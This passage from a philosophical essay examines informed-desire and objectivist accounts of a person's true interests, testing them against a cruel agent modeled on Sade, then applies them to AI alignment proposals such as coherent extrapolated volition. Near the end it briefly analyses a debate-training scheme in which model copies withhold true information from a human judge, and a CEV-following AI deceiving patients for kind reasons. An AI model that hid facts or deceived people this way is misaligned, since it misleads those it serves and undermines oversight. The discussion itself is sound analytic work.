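The account also commits the conditional fallacy. A factory worker whose boss bullies him may want to join a union for protection, but in optimal conditions nobody would bully him, so he would have no such wish. Taken literally, the account implies that joining a union is not in his true interest, although he is the sort of person critical theorists want to help. Geuss considered a related complaint, that the approach is utopian and yields results irrelevant to people in their actual circumstances. Gilabert thinks social critics could still use the approach to show that present conditions are defective and to recommend moving closer to better ones.

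One possible repair uses Railton's advice model. If the worker had grown up in optimal conditions, he would presumably want his actual, bullied self to join the union. The repair works less well for Sade. A kind, well-raised Sade would certainly want the actual Sade to stop torturing people, but mainly for the victims' sake. His wish would not show that stopping was good for Sade, just as a man's wish that his neighbour would clean their shared path does not show that cleaning it is good for the neighbour.

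### Which conditions count as optimal?

To use the account, we need to know what deprivation and coercion are. Lacking food is deprivation, unlike lacking a yacht, because people need food. For every claim that people need something, the political theorist William Connolly asked what they need it for. McCoy (2014), in *"False Consciousness" and Democracy*, uses Connolly's analysis to show how quickly such claims become controversial. For example, someone may say that people need a liberal education to choose their own idea of a good life. A critic can answer that making that choice is a cultural ideal, not a need.

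Coercion raises a similar difficulty. Parents who stop a small boy from tormenting the cat are restraining him against his will. If optimal conditions exclude all such restraint, a boy raised under them might become a sadist. If they allow it, we need a reason to call this restraint education and other restraint coercion. The obvious reason is that learning not to be cruel is good for the boy or for those around him, but then we are relying on a view about what is good to specify the conditions.

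Geoffrey Hawthorn noted a related problem in *Ideal Speech*, a review for the London Review of Books. Some critics object to "surplus repression", meaning repression that people have no legitimate interest in, but they cannot identify it without a theory of people's legitimate interests. *Is there an emancipatory interest?* (Honneth, 2019) reports a similar objection to Habermas's comparison of critical theory with psychoanalysis, namely that social theorists, unlike analysts, have no clear criteria for telling successful development from failure.

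A defender could describe the conditions in neutral terms, as enough to eat, no violence and no threats. This would avoid the circularity, much as excluding evaluative facts does for the informed self. But someone who grew up in these conditions could still be cruel, as the informed self could.

### Habermas's ideal speech situation

Habermas thought people could discover the right conditions by examining what they already take for granted when they talk to one another. In an ideal speech situation, everyone concerned can debate freely and without limit, constrained only by "the peculiar force of the better argument". Skinner, in The New York Review of Books, compared this with the state of nature in Locke and Rousseau. On this view, institutions are legitimate if we can imagine free and equal people creating them with the unforced consent of everyone affected.

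On this view, people have a form of false consciousness if they wrongly believe that they acquired their beliefs about legitimate institutions in a rational way. They never freely debated whether to accept their economic system, for example, and Habermas expected that they would reject their present beliefs about it once they realised this. Hawthorn sets out the argument that leads from speech to true interests:

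1. Human beings speak.
2. When they speak, they anticipate an ideal speech situation in which they are free and uncoerced.
3. Free and uncoerced speakers would see clearly what is true and false, including what is true and false about themselves.
4. They would therefore know where their true interests lie.

Nobody has ever been in such a situation. An article in The Point defending Habermas against Geuss admits that public debate about Brexit fell far short of it, but notes that Habermas had always presented the situation as counterfactual.

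If step 2 is true, critical theorists don't have to choose the optimal conditions themselves, because everyone who speaks is already committed to them. Geuss doubted that ninth-century French serfs or the Yanomamö of the early twentieth century were committed to free discussion. In *The Last Nineteenth-Century German Philosopher*, published on the Verso Books site in 2019, he added that showing certain conditions of communication to be universal would not be enough, because Habermas had called them "transcendental". This implied that they were also necessary and that they determined in advance how people had to evaluate things and act.

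Sade might also seem to be a counterexample, since he could talk a victim into his house without caring whether she freely agreed to anything. Habermas held that manipulative uses of language are parasitic on honest ones, because people can manipulate others only if their listeners think they are trying to reach an understanding. This seems right about lies, but liars can depend on other people's honesty without being committed to free discussion themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, most commentators agree that Habermas's arguments failed to establish that the honest use of language is more basic.

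Even if Sade had that commitment, a free discussion might not change him. It could correct any false beliefs about his victims or himself, but in the Sade case he has none.

Habermas later stopped equating truth with what everyone would agree on in ideal conditions, but kept the connection between agreement and moral rightness, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. On his principle of universalization, a moral norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects on each person's interests if people generally followed it. A norm that allowed Sade to torture people would fail this test, because his victims could not accept it.

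A norm that forbids torture might also fail Habermas's test, because Sade may be unwilling to accept its consequences for his own interests. Habermas could say that only reasonable objections count, and that participants must consider matters from one another's point of view. But Sade can fully understand his victims' point of view and enjoy what he understands. Reasonableness would exclude his objection only if it included some concern for the victims.

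Habermas does not expect everyone to agree on what makes a particular person's life good. In the encyclopedia's example, whether a career in medicine makes sense for Tom depends on his background, talents and desires. Habermas's later theory therefore offers a way to condemn what Sade does to other people, but it no longer implies that free discussion would reveal the same kind of good life for everyone.

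### Goods that do not depend on what people want

Objectivists don't need any of these imagined conditions. Leiter finds a fairly modest form of objectivism in Marx. He distinguishes intrinsic interests, in things that are ends in themselves or essential to survival, from extrinsic interests, in the means to those things. The French peasants who fought for bourgeois liberties were mistaken about their extrinsic interests. Leiter points out that such mistakes matter only if critics are right about the intrinsic interests at stake.

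On Leiter's reading, Marx thought that everyone has an intrinsic interest in basic needs such as food, clothing, shelter and leisure. People also need to do productive work for its own sake, since human beings make things, and make them beautiful, even when they have no physical need to. Leiter thinks someone worn down by a lifetime of wage labour might not realise that she has this need.

None of this shows that cruelty is bad for Sade. He has enough to eat, and he can write novels or devise elaborate tortures for their own sake. Leiter is confident that Marx would not have approved of gratuitous cruelty, because Marx cared about people's physical and psychological well-being, but that concern only gives a reason to protect Sade's victims.

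Gilabert defends a fuller objectivism and argues that critics of ideology need it. He starts from how people explain changes in what they want. Someone who leaves a dull job for an absorbing one may say that absorbing work is better for her and would have been even when she did not want it. But if things were good for her only because she wanted them, absorbing work would have become good for her only when she started to want it. This is a strong objection to basing her good on her actual desires, but a weaker one to a perfect-knowledge account, because she might have wanted absorbing work all along if she had known what it was like.

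Gilabert also objects to Geuss's two approaches on the grounds that they don't explain what makes something good for a person. If well-informed people in good conditions want friendship, that may be evidence that friendship is good for them, but it does not explain why. The reading notes in *On Needs and Interests* make Geuss sound closer to Gilabert than he may have been. According to the notes, perfect knowledge and optimal conditions both matter because they make people aware of their real needs. On that interpretation, a person's needs determine their true interests, and knowledge only helps the person discover them.

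Defenders of perfect-knowledge accounts would say that informed desires make things good. Gilabert finds it more plausible that people should want things because those things are good. The Sade case gives Gilabert's view some support, because it is hard to believe that any desire, however horrible, would make its object good if the person were fully informed.

### Can an objectivist deny that cruelty benefits Sade?

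Whether objective goods define true interests better depends on which goods the objectivist accepts. Many objectivists list pleasure, knowledge, achievement and friendship among them. To decide whether something belongs on the list, Gilabert uses a test from the philosopher Brad Hooker. We imagine two lives that are as similar as possible, except that one contains more of that thing, and consider which is better for the person living it. Law's two sadists are such a pair, and the one who enjoyed the torture seems better off. If every pleasure is on the list, torture gives Sade something good.

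Gilabert accepts that wrongdoers can gain from doing wrong. He says that abusive bosses might be worse off in some respects if a reform stopped them from humiliating their workers, though they would also benefit because they could develop their capacities for empathy and cooperation. He would support the reform mainly because it was morally right and helped the workers more than it hurt the bosses.

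An objectivist who denies that Sade gains anything has to exclude cruel pleasures from the goods that count. Perfectionists hold that people's lives go well to the extent that they develop and use their capacities. Traditional perfectionists counted the capacities that belong to human nature, but Gilabert points out that some widespread human features may be worthless or even pernicious. The capacity to enjoy cruelty could be one of them. He therefore counts only a person's valuable features, which excludes Sade's talent for torture if we have already judged it worthless.

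Neera Badhwar takes a more Aristotelian approach, on which objective values depend on human needs, interests, reason and emotions. The *Review of Badhwar, Well-being* (2016) describes how such values could be used to dispute the well-being of several supposedly happy people, including the grass counter and someone so lazy that they choose every day to return to a machine that simulates a pleasant life. An Aristotelian could add that Sade lacks emotions people need to live well with others. But according to the review, Badhwar does not give a systematic account of which ends are worthwhile.

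### Can something be good for people if it leaves them cold?

Objectivists reject Railton's requirement that a person's good connect with what that person would find compelling. He called a view without that connection an "intolerably alienated conception" of someone's good. If Sade spent thirty years helping the poor and hated every hour of it, an objectivist who thinks kindness is good for people whatever their attitudes would have to say that those years were good for him in at least one respect. The poor would clearly have benefited, but it is hard to see how Sade would have.

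Gilabert replies that people must cherish and want a good such as friendship to engage with it fully. Sade would therefore miss much of the benefit, although Gilabert does not think every gain in well-being requires a favourable attitude. McCoy shows that objective interests can also vary between people because of their choices. Eating 4,000 calories a day is good for a professional cyclist, who chose that career, but would harm most other people. McCoy adds that such choices create interests only within a range of valuable projects, so Sade cannot give himself an interest in torture by choosing it as a career.

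At the end of the appendix that discusses the grass counter, Parfit considered a compromise in which what is good for people may be doing worthwhile things that they also strongly want to do. The table applies this idea and two simpler forms of objectivism to a Sade who loves torture and hates being kind.

| What makes a life go well | Does Sade gain from torture? | Does he gain from kindness? |
|---|---|---|
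| Any item on a list that includes pleasure and kindness | Yes, the pleasure | Yes |
| Using valuable capacities, such as empathy | No | Yes, if he uses them |
| Doing worthwhile things that he also wants to do | No | No |

The compromise meets Railton's requirement without implying that cruelty is good for Sade. If he loved nothing worthwhile, very little would be good for him, which seems reasonable. But the compromise needs a standard for what is worthwhile, and perfect-knowledge accounts were attractive partly because they seemed not to need one.

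### Who may say what someone's real interests are?

A standard that does not depend on what people want may also be dangerous if the wrong people use it. McCoy quotes Michael Rosen, who challenges those who diagnose false consciousness to explain what entitles them to think they know better than the people they criticise.

"Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), by Isaiah Berlin, contains the best-known warning about theories that divide people into an everyday self, which has the desires they know about, and a "real" self, which is rational and wants what is truly good for them. A ruler who accepts this division can ignore what people say they want and oppress them "in the name, and on behalf, of their 'real' selves". Berlin allowed that coercing people for their own good may sometimes be justified, but he objected to the further claim that they are not being coerced at all, because their real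 selves have agreed. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

The warning applies to perfect-knowledge accounts as much as to objectivism. Even if Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to drink clear fluids, Lonnie has not consented, and nobody may force him to drink them on the ground that he has.

Political theorists who study power have nevertheless found it hard to do without the concept of real interests. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that the most effective use of power is to shape what people want, so that they never have a grievance. To detect this kind of power, a researcher needs to know what people would want without it. Lukes suggested looking at how they behave when the power over them weakens. In one of his examples, members of India's lowest castes had sometimes converted to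 religions that offered an escape from the caste system.

Connolly proposed a test closer to Mill's. On this test, one policy is more in a person's real interest than another if the person, having experienced the results of both, would choose the results of the first. Both tests offer some protection against the danger Berlin described, because they depend on what the people concerned would choose. Geuss, whom Gilabert quotes, described a similar safeguard in critical theory, where the people a theory addresses "must be the final judges of whether or not they are being coerced".

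These tests were meant for people with too little power, and applying them to Sade doesn't make his interests any less cruel. If other people had less power over him, he would be freer to do what he already wants. He could also experience the results of both kindness and cruelty and still choose cruelty.

Because objectivists deny that people's choices settle what is good for them, they face the charge of authoritarianism. Gilabert replies that a claim about someone's interests can be true without giving anyone permission to impose it. A critic may be right that a job is stunting and still be wrong to talk down to the worker who has it. People have a moral right to help set the terms on which they live, and they often know better than others what benefits them. Gilabert also thinks that making one's own decisions is part of well-being, so paternalism usually harms the people it is supposed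 to help. He would give workers real opportunities for better work without forcing anyone to take them.

He adds that subjectivism can also be dogmatic, because "I am doing what I want" would silence any objection. This criticism is fair against views based on actual desires, but someone who accepts a perfect-knowledge account can always admit to being badly informed. *Moral Sense and Objective Interests* (2000), a doctoral thesis from the University of Toronto, argues that avoiding objective interests also has dangers. If ideology has shaped a woman's whole sense of who she is, critics who refuse to go beyond her own aims may be unable to say that anyone has wronged her.

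Gilabert shows that objectivists do not have to be authoritarian. But his safeguard against authoritarianism is the set of moral limits he places on promoting people's well-being, and a ruler could accept his theory of well-being while ignoring those limits. A ruler who claimed to know what his subjects would want if they were better informed could be just as dangerous.

The authorities don't need to take this risk with Sade. They can lock him up to protect other people, whether or not prison is good for him. If they also told him that his real self had chosen prison, they would be making the claim that Berlin objected to.

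## What follows for AI systems meant to serve people's informed or extrapolated wishes?

Berlin warned about rulers who claim to know what their subjects would really want. Some AI researchers have proposed building a machine that would work this out and act on the answer. Its designers would have to decide what should happen if someone's informed wishes are cruel, a question philosophers can leave open.

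### Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky says that in a sense Fred wants box B, and calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

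Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to apply this reasoning to all of humanity. It would model people's minds and predict what they would want if:

- they knew more;
- they thought faster, which also covers thinking better;
- they were more like the people they wish they were;
- they had "grown up farther together", so that the prediction includes their influence on one another.

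The first two conditions resemble Railton's. The third goes further by changing people's characters as well as their beliefs, though only in ways they would choose.

Three terms describe how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Nadia's choice between the farm and the city would be another example. Muddle is inconsistency, as when someone would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he had none. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI must stop safely rather than guess.

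The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, which takes more than a majority. Strong, consistent opposition from 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might agree that they did not want to become paperclips, without agreeing on pizza toppings. Yudkowsky also wanted a lower threshold for preventing things than for bringing them about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

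Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules before he finished the essay. He came to think that requiring so much agreement at the start might make it too hard to correct the programmers' mistakes. In his revised view, the main purpose of the first extrapolation was to find out what sort of process people would want to replace it. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

Yudkowsky shared some of Berlin's worry. He thought that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should let the matter drop, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. But he did not think this rule suited a superintelligence. He thought a genie that warned Fred his wish would kill him, and then granted it because he insisted, would be little better than a murderer.

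### Does the extrapolation need one right answer?

Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author surveyed moral philosophy and psychology and concluded that human values are complex and hard to specify. They recommended "ideal preference theories of value" as a promising basis for machine ethics. That recommendation made Sobel's objections to fully informed selves relevant to AI, and Muehlhauser and Williamson discussed them in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*.

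Their reply depends on the difference between a definition and a procedure. A definition of a person's good has to give a plausible answer in every possible case, while an AI needs only a reliable way to find out what to do in the cases it will meet. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest extrapolating many versions of a person, from different ages and along different paths. Some of these versions would vote and make trades in a parliament, so no single one would have to compare every life.

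Nadia's parliament might reach a compromise between the farm and the city, such as a medical practice in a quiet town. But the designers would have to decide how many seats to give to the versions of her that tried the farm first, and that decision could determine the result. If Nadia has no single informed preference, the parliament cannot discover one or even approximate it.

Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that people cannot keep trying forever to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions. They have to create themselves, often in the here and now. This applies to Nadia. An AI could tell her a great deal about both lives, but if the facts don't determine who she will become, she still has to choose.

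Yudkowsky hoped the AI would give humanity "emergency first aid" and leave people to work out their own philosophies. He thought that people who relied on their volitions for answers might one day get the reply, "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition."

### Extrapolating one cruel man

Yudkowsky considered malicious wishes in an example where Fred decides to murder Steve, explaining that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, but also that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. It predicts that Fred with less hatred would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

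Fred could understand perfectly well that he hates Steve and still want to kill him. The desire goes away because he wishes to be a better person, a wish the Marquis de Sade of the objection doesn't have. If Sade wished to be rid of some lingering guilt, making him more like the person he wished he were would make him crueller. Yudkowsky also wanted people to have a say in which of their desires the extrapolation includes, and Sade would include his cruelty.

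Growing up "farther together" with other people might or might not soften Sade, and the prediction has to match whichever would happen. If it would not soften him, an AI that served only his extrapolated wishes would help him torture people.

Yudkowsky says that he would not murder Steve in any case, because he need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. He asks only whether the murder would count as helping Fred. Railton similarly distinguishes what is good for Sade from what is right. But an AI whose only goal was to carry out one person's extrapolated wishes would have no ethics of its own that could stop it from acting on them. This is why the debate about Putin depended on guesses about how rare incurable cruelty is.

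### Would other people's wishes cancel the cruelty?

Extrapolating everyone's wishes together looks safer because, Yudkowsky argues, hatreds tend to conflict with one another. In his examples, Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, so their malicious wishes cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up.

Whether this works depends on who hates whom. Yudkowsky gives no formula for coherence, but a simple sum with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose that, among 100 people, each person who favours a proposal adds 1, each who objects on principle subtracts 1, and each intended victim subtracts 10.

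| Proposal | For | Against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty people may torture the other fifty, who would like to do the same to them | 50 | 500 | −450 |
| Five sadists may torture one person, and everyone else objects | 5 | 104 | −99 |
| Eighty people may torture one person, and the other nineteen object | 80 | 29 | +51 |
| Anyone may create artificial victims and torture them, which eighty favour and twenty oppose | 80 | 20 | +60 |

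Cruelty cancels out in the top two rows because the victims are numerous or have many defenders. It doesn't in the third row because the haters agree on a target, as in the case of the crowd in the public square. The victims in the last row have no say because they do not exist when the AI counts people's wishes.

The last row adapts Yudkowsky's own example. He asks what would happen if only 20% of people cared about being nice, even after extrapolation. The rest might support a rule that anyone with computing power can do anything with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. Supporters would lose nothing under this rule. Even people who weren't sadists could support it if they valued their own freedom and didn't care what a few sadists did with theirs. The majority might also vote to stop counting the wishes of the other 20%.

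Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility". He thinks most people probably do wish to be better, but admits that this is only his intuition, which he describes as worthless evidence. He still rejects having the programmers build in a bill of rights, because they would be imposing their own morality on everyone. If he wrote ten rights himself, he expects he would get at least three wrong. He also rejects making the AI extrapolate compassion and ignore hatred. The AI would already be extrapolating people's judgement that compassion is better, so he leaves it to them to apply any filter like Harsanyi's.

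His safeguard is a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would review the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. The programmers could also refuse to go ahead, but they could not adjust the outcome to suit themselves. If everyone refused to accept a cruel outcome, he would allow perhaps three attempts with different versions of the procedure.

A Last Judge who rejected an outcome because it was cruel would be using a standard that humanity's extrapolated wishes had failed to meet. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he says there are things he would refuse to help people get even if they coherently wanted them. But the judge might also reject moral progress. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

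### Why Gabriel looks beyond informed preferences

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, compares six possible aims for an AI system, mostly in cases where it serves one person, and finds a problem with each.

| Target | What the AI does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person literally says | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
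| Expressed intentions | What the person means | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | People choose things that harm them, want to harm others and get used to deprivation |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Harmful aims can remain |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | It may be wrong to give it to them |
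| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines this | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Informed preferences improve on revealed ones because they correct errors of fact and reasoning. But Gabriel, following Hume, holds that full information is compatible with any aim, including harming oneself or others. This is the second step of the Sade objection. Gabriel concludes that designers may still need to limit what the AI can do for people, even if it knows exactly what they would want.

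Requiring people's aims to be rational as well might exclude the grass counter's hobby, but Gabriel doesn't rely on this because philosophers disagree too much about which aims are rational. He thinks an AI that promoted objective interests would be less likely to harm people, but it would still need a way to weigh one person's interests against another's. It would certainly need one if Law is right that sadists benefit from their pleasures.

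Gabriel therefore prefers to aim at values, which can combine instructions, interests and moral limits. Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people do as they wish unless they harm someone else. The phrase "as the person or society defines this" is a weak point because Sade might define morality to suit himself. Gabriel responds by looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. This still relies on what people would accept after reflection, but it tests rules for living together rather than each person's desires.

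### Supplying only the missing information

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, turn one part of Yudkowsky's idea into mathematics. A buyer has to choose between several options, and a function U gives the value of each option in each possible state of the world. She doesn't know which state is the actual one, so she picks the option with the highest expected value. If she buys a piece of information I at price p, she may pick a better one. The value of I to her is:

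U(her choice with I) − U(her choice without I) − p

She can only estimate this value from what she has learned so far, so a seller may profit from revealing only some of the facts. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One fact would raise her estimate to 40%, and a further fact would lower it to 20%. Her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she sees only the first fact, she will value it at 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9), or about 0.31. If she sees both, the same calculation gives about 0.04. A seller who knows both facts therefore has a reason to hide the second.

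The solution would be to judge a piece of information, I, by the buyer's "most fully informed" score, E[U(I) | K]. This is the value she would expect I to have if she knew everything the seller knows, K. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say that an AI that used this score to choose what to tell her would be following her extrapolated volition, because it would lead her to do what she would do if she were as smart as the AI.

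To get closer to this score in a market, they let an AI agent inspect information on the buyer's behalf and buy further information to help it judge the first offer. The agent must remember everything it learns. Suppose a buyer is choosing between raw beans, rice and boiled beans, and boiled beans are the best choice. One seller offers a warning that beans are toxic, and another adds that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent used the second fact only to judge the warning and then forgot it, the buyer would settle for rice.

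One proposal for training AI models is to have copies of the same model take turns adding information. When no copy has anything worthwhile to add, a human rewards each one according to how much its contribution improved the decision. A copy that misleads the human risks having the next copy expose it.

But this method can also keep true information hidden. Suppose the human has to choose between options 0 and 1. Option 0 looks better, but all the model's information shows that option 1 is better by one unit. One piece of information, I₁, supports option 1, and another, I₂, seems to refute I₁. Both are easy to provide. A third, I₃, answers I₂ but costs 100 units to provide, which isn't worth it for a gain of one. The first copy therefore predicts that it would lose the argument and withholds I₁, so the human picks option 0. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that such losses can never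 exceed the cost of defending the truth.

Even if they succeed, the method will correct only a lack of information. It takes U as given, so new facts change the buyer's beliefs about the world but not her values. It would help Fred find his diamond. If Sade were the buyer, U would be high when his victims suffered, and the AI might earn its largest reward by telling him how to avoid arrest. His victims' losses would not enter the calculation unless he cared about them. The model also omits Yudkowsky's other safeguards, such as the wish to be a better person and the need for other people's agreement.

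### A floor under people's wishes

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that designers should set some requirements that no one's preferences can override. They are mainly worried about people's actual preferences. About 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. An AI that reflected local opinion would have to endorse physical punishment wherever most parents did.

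They propose that an AI should solve people's problems as competently as it can within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. It may not break these limits to get better results. Within them, it can adapt to differences in values, such as how much weight a culture gives to family or independence.

Kazeev and Phan apply the floor to CEV as well. They object that CEV judges everything by what humanity would want, so the AI would deceive people for kind reasons if idealised people approved. It might, for example, exaggerate how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. Under their proposal, the AI would have to tell the truth whatever idealised people wanted. They defend the floor by arguing that almost any set of goals needs accurate information, honesty and predictable rules to succeed.

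The Sade case seems to need a limit that no wish can override, but these limits are not about cruelty. An accurate AI would tell parents that hitting children harms them, which might change the mind of a parent who wants a child to thrive but would not deter someone who wants the child to suffer. The rule of law would stop the AI from helping with torture where torture is illegal. But Kazeev and Phan use the term to mean that rules apply predictably to everyone, not that every law is just, and parents may still legally hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions.

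An openly cruel person could therefore ask for something legal without lying or asking for a lie. Kazeev and Phan say that AI systems should keep separate safeguards against lawful but harmful requests, and a system would have to rely mostly on these in such cases. The safeguards would be hard to defend in the way Kazeev and Phan defend the floor, because Sade needs accurate information and predictable rules to get what he wants, but he does not need an AI that refuses to be cruel.

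### The standards of a good assistant

Much of the research on aligning AI with human values does not address these questions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. The 79% figure is approximate because the reviewers agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values.

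In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target because people form them from deeper values and reasons. The standard theory of rational choice covers how to pursue preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. They think informed preferences work for someone who is still learning what she likes, but not for someone whose values change through choice, drift or an oppressive environment, because her later preferences may be no better informed than her earlier ones.

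*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) raises the related objection that anyone who wants to correct people's preferences has to decide what counts as full information, which preferences alone cannot settle. It also criticizes written principles such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec, because plain text does not show how values fit together or what justifies them. The paper proposes that AI systems represent the reasons behind people's values, so that the systems can tell values apart from addictions and passing fads. This might exclude Curval, who sounds like an addict. It would help less against a sadist who had reflected on his cruelty and could explain what he saw in it, because the paper leaves open which values people should endorse.

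Tan and colleagues deal with cruelty more directly. They think a general-purpose AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, whatever its user prefers. When two options are hard to compare, as Nadia's are, it should help her understand them and not pretend to know which is better. If someone wants to hurt a person out of anger, it might try to talk him out of it, and if he asks it to harm someone directly, it might refuse. It could refuse Sade however well informed he was, without having to show that torture was bad for him or that he would lose interest in it if he knew more.

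This leaves the question of who sets the standards. One common answer is to add up everyone's preferences, which AI researchers often support with a theorem of Harsanyi's. If each person's preferences and the AI's own obey the usual axioms of rational choice, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its goal must be a weighted sum:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ measures how well an outcome satisfies the first person's preferences, and w₁ is that person's weight. The theorem doesn't require people's desires to be decent, so with equal weights, Sade's desire to torture counts as much as anyone else's equally strong desire.

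Tan and colleagues propose that everyone affected negotiate the standards instead. But a Sade too powerful to fear other people's cruelty would have no more reason to compromise in these negotiations than in the agreement Goodin considered. Kazeev and Phan add that negotiations among people with harmful values may produce standards that reflect those values. To prevent this, the negotiators would have to rule out some demands in advance, however well informed the people making them were.
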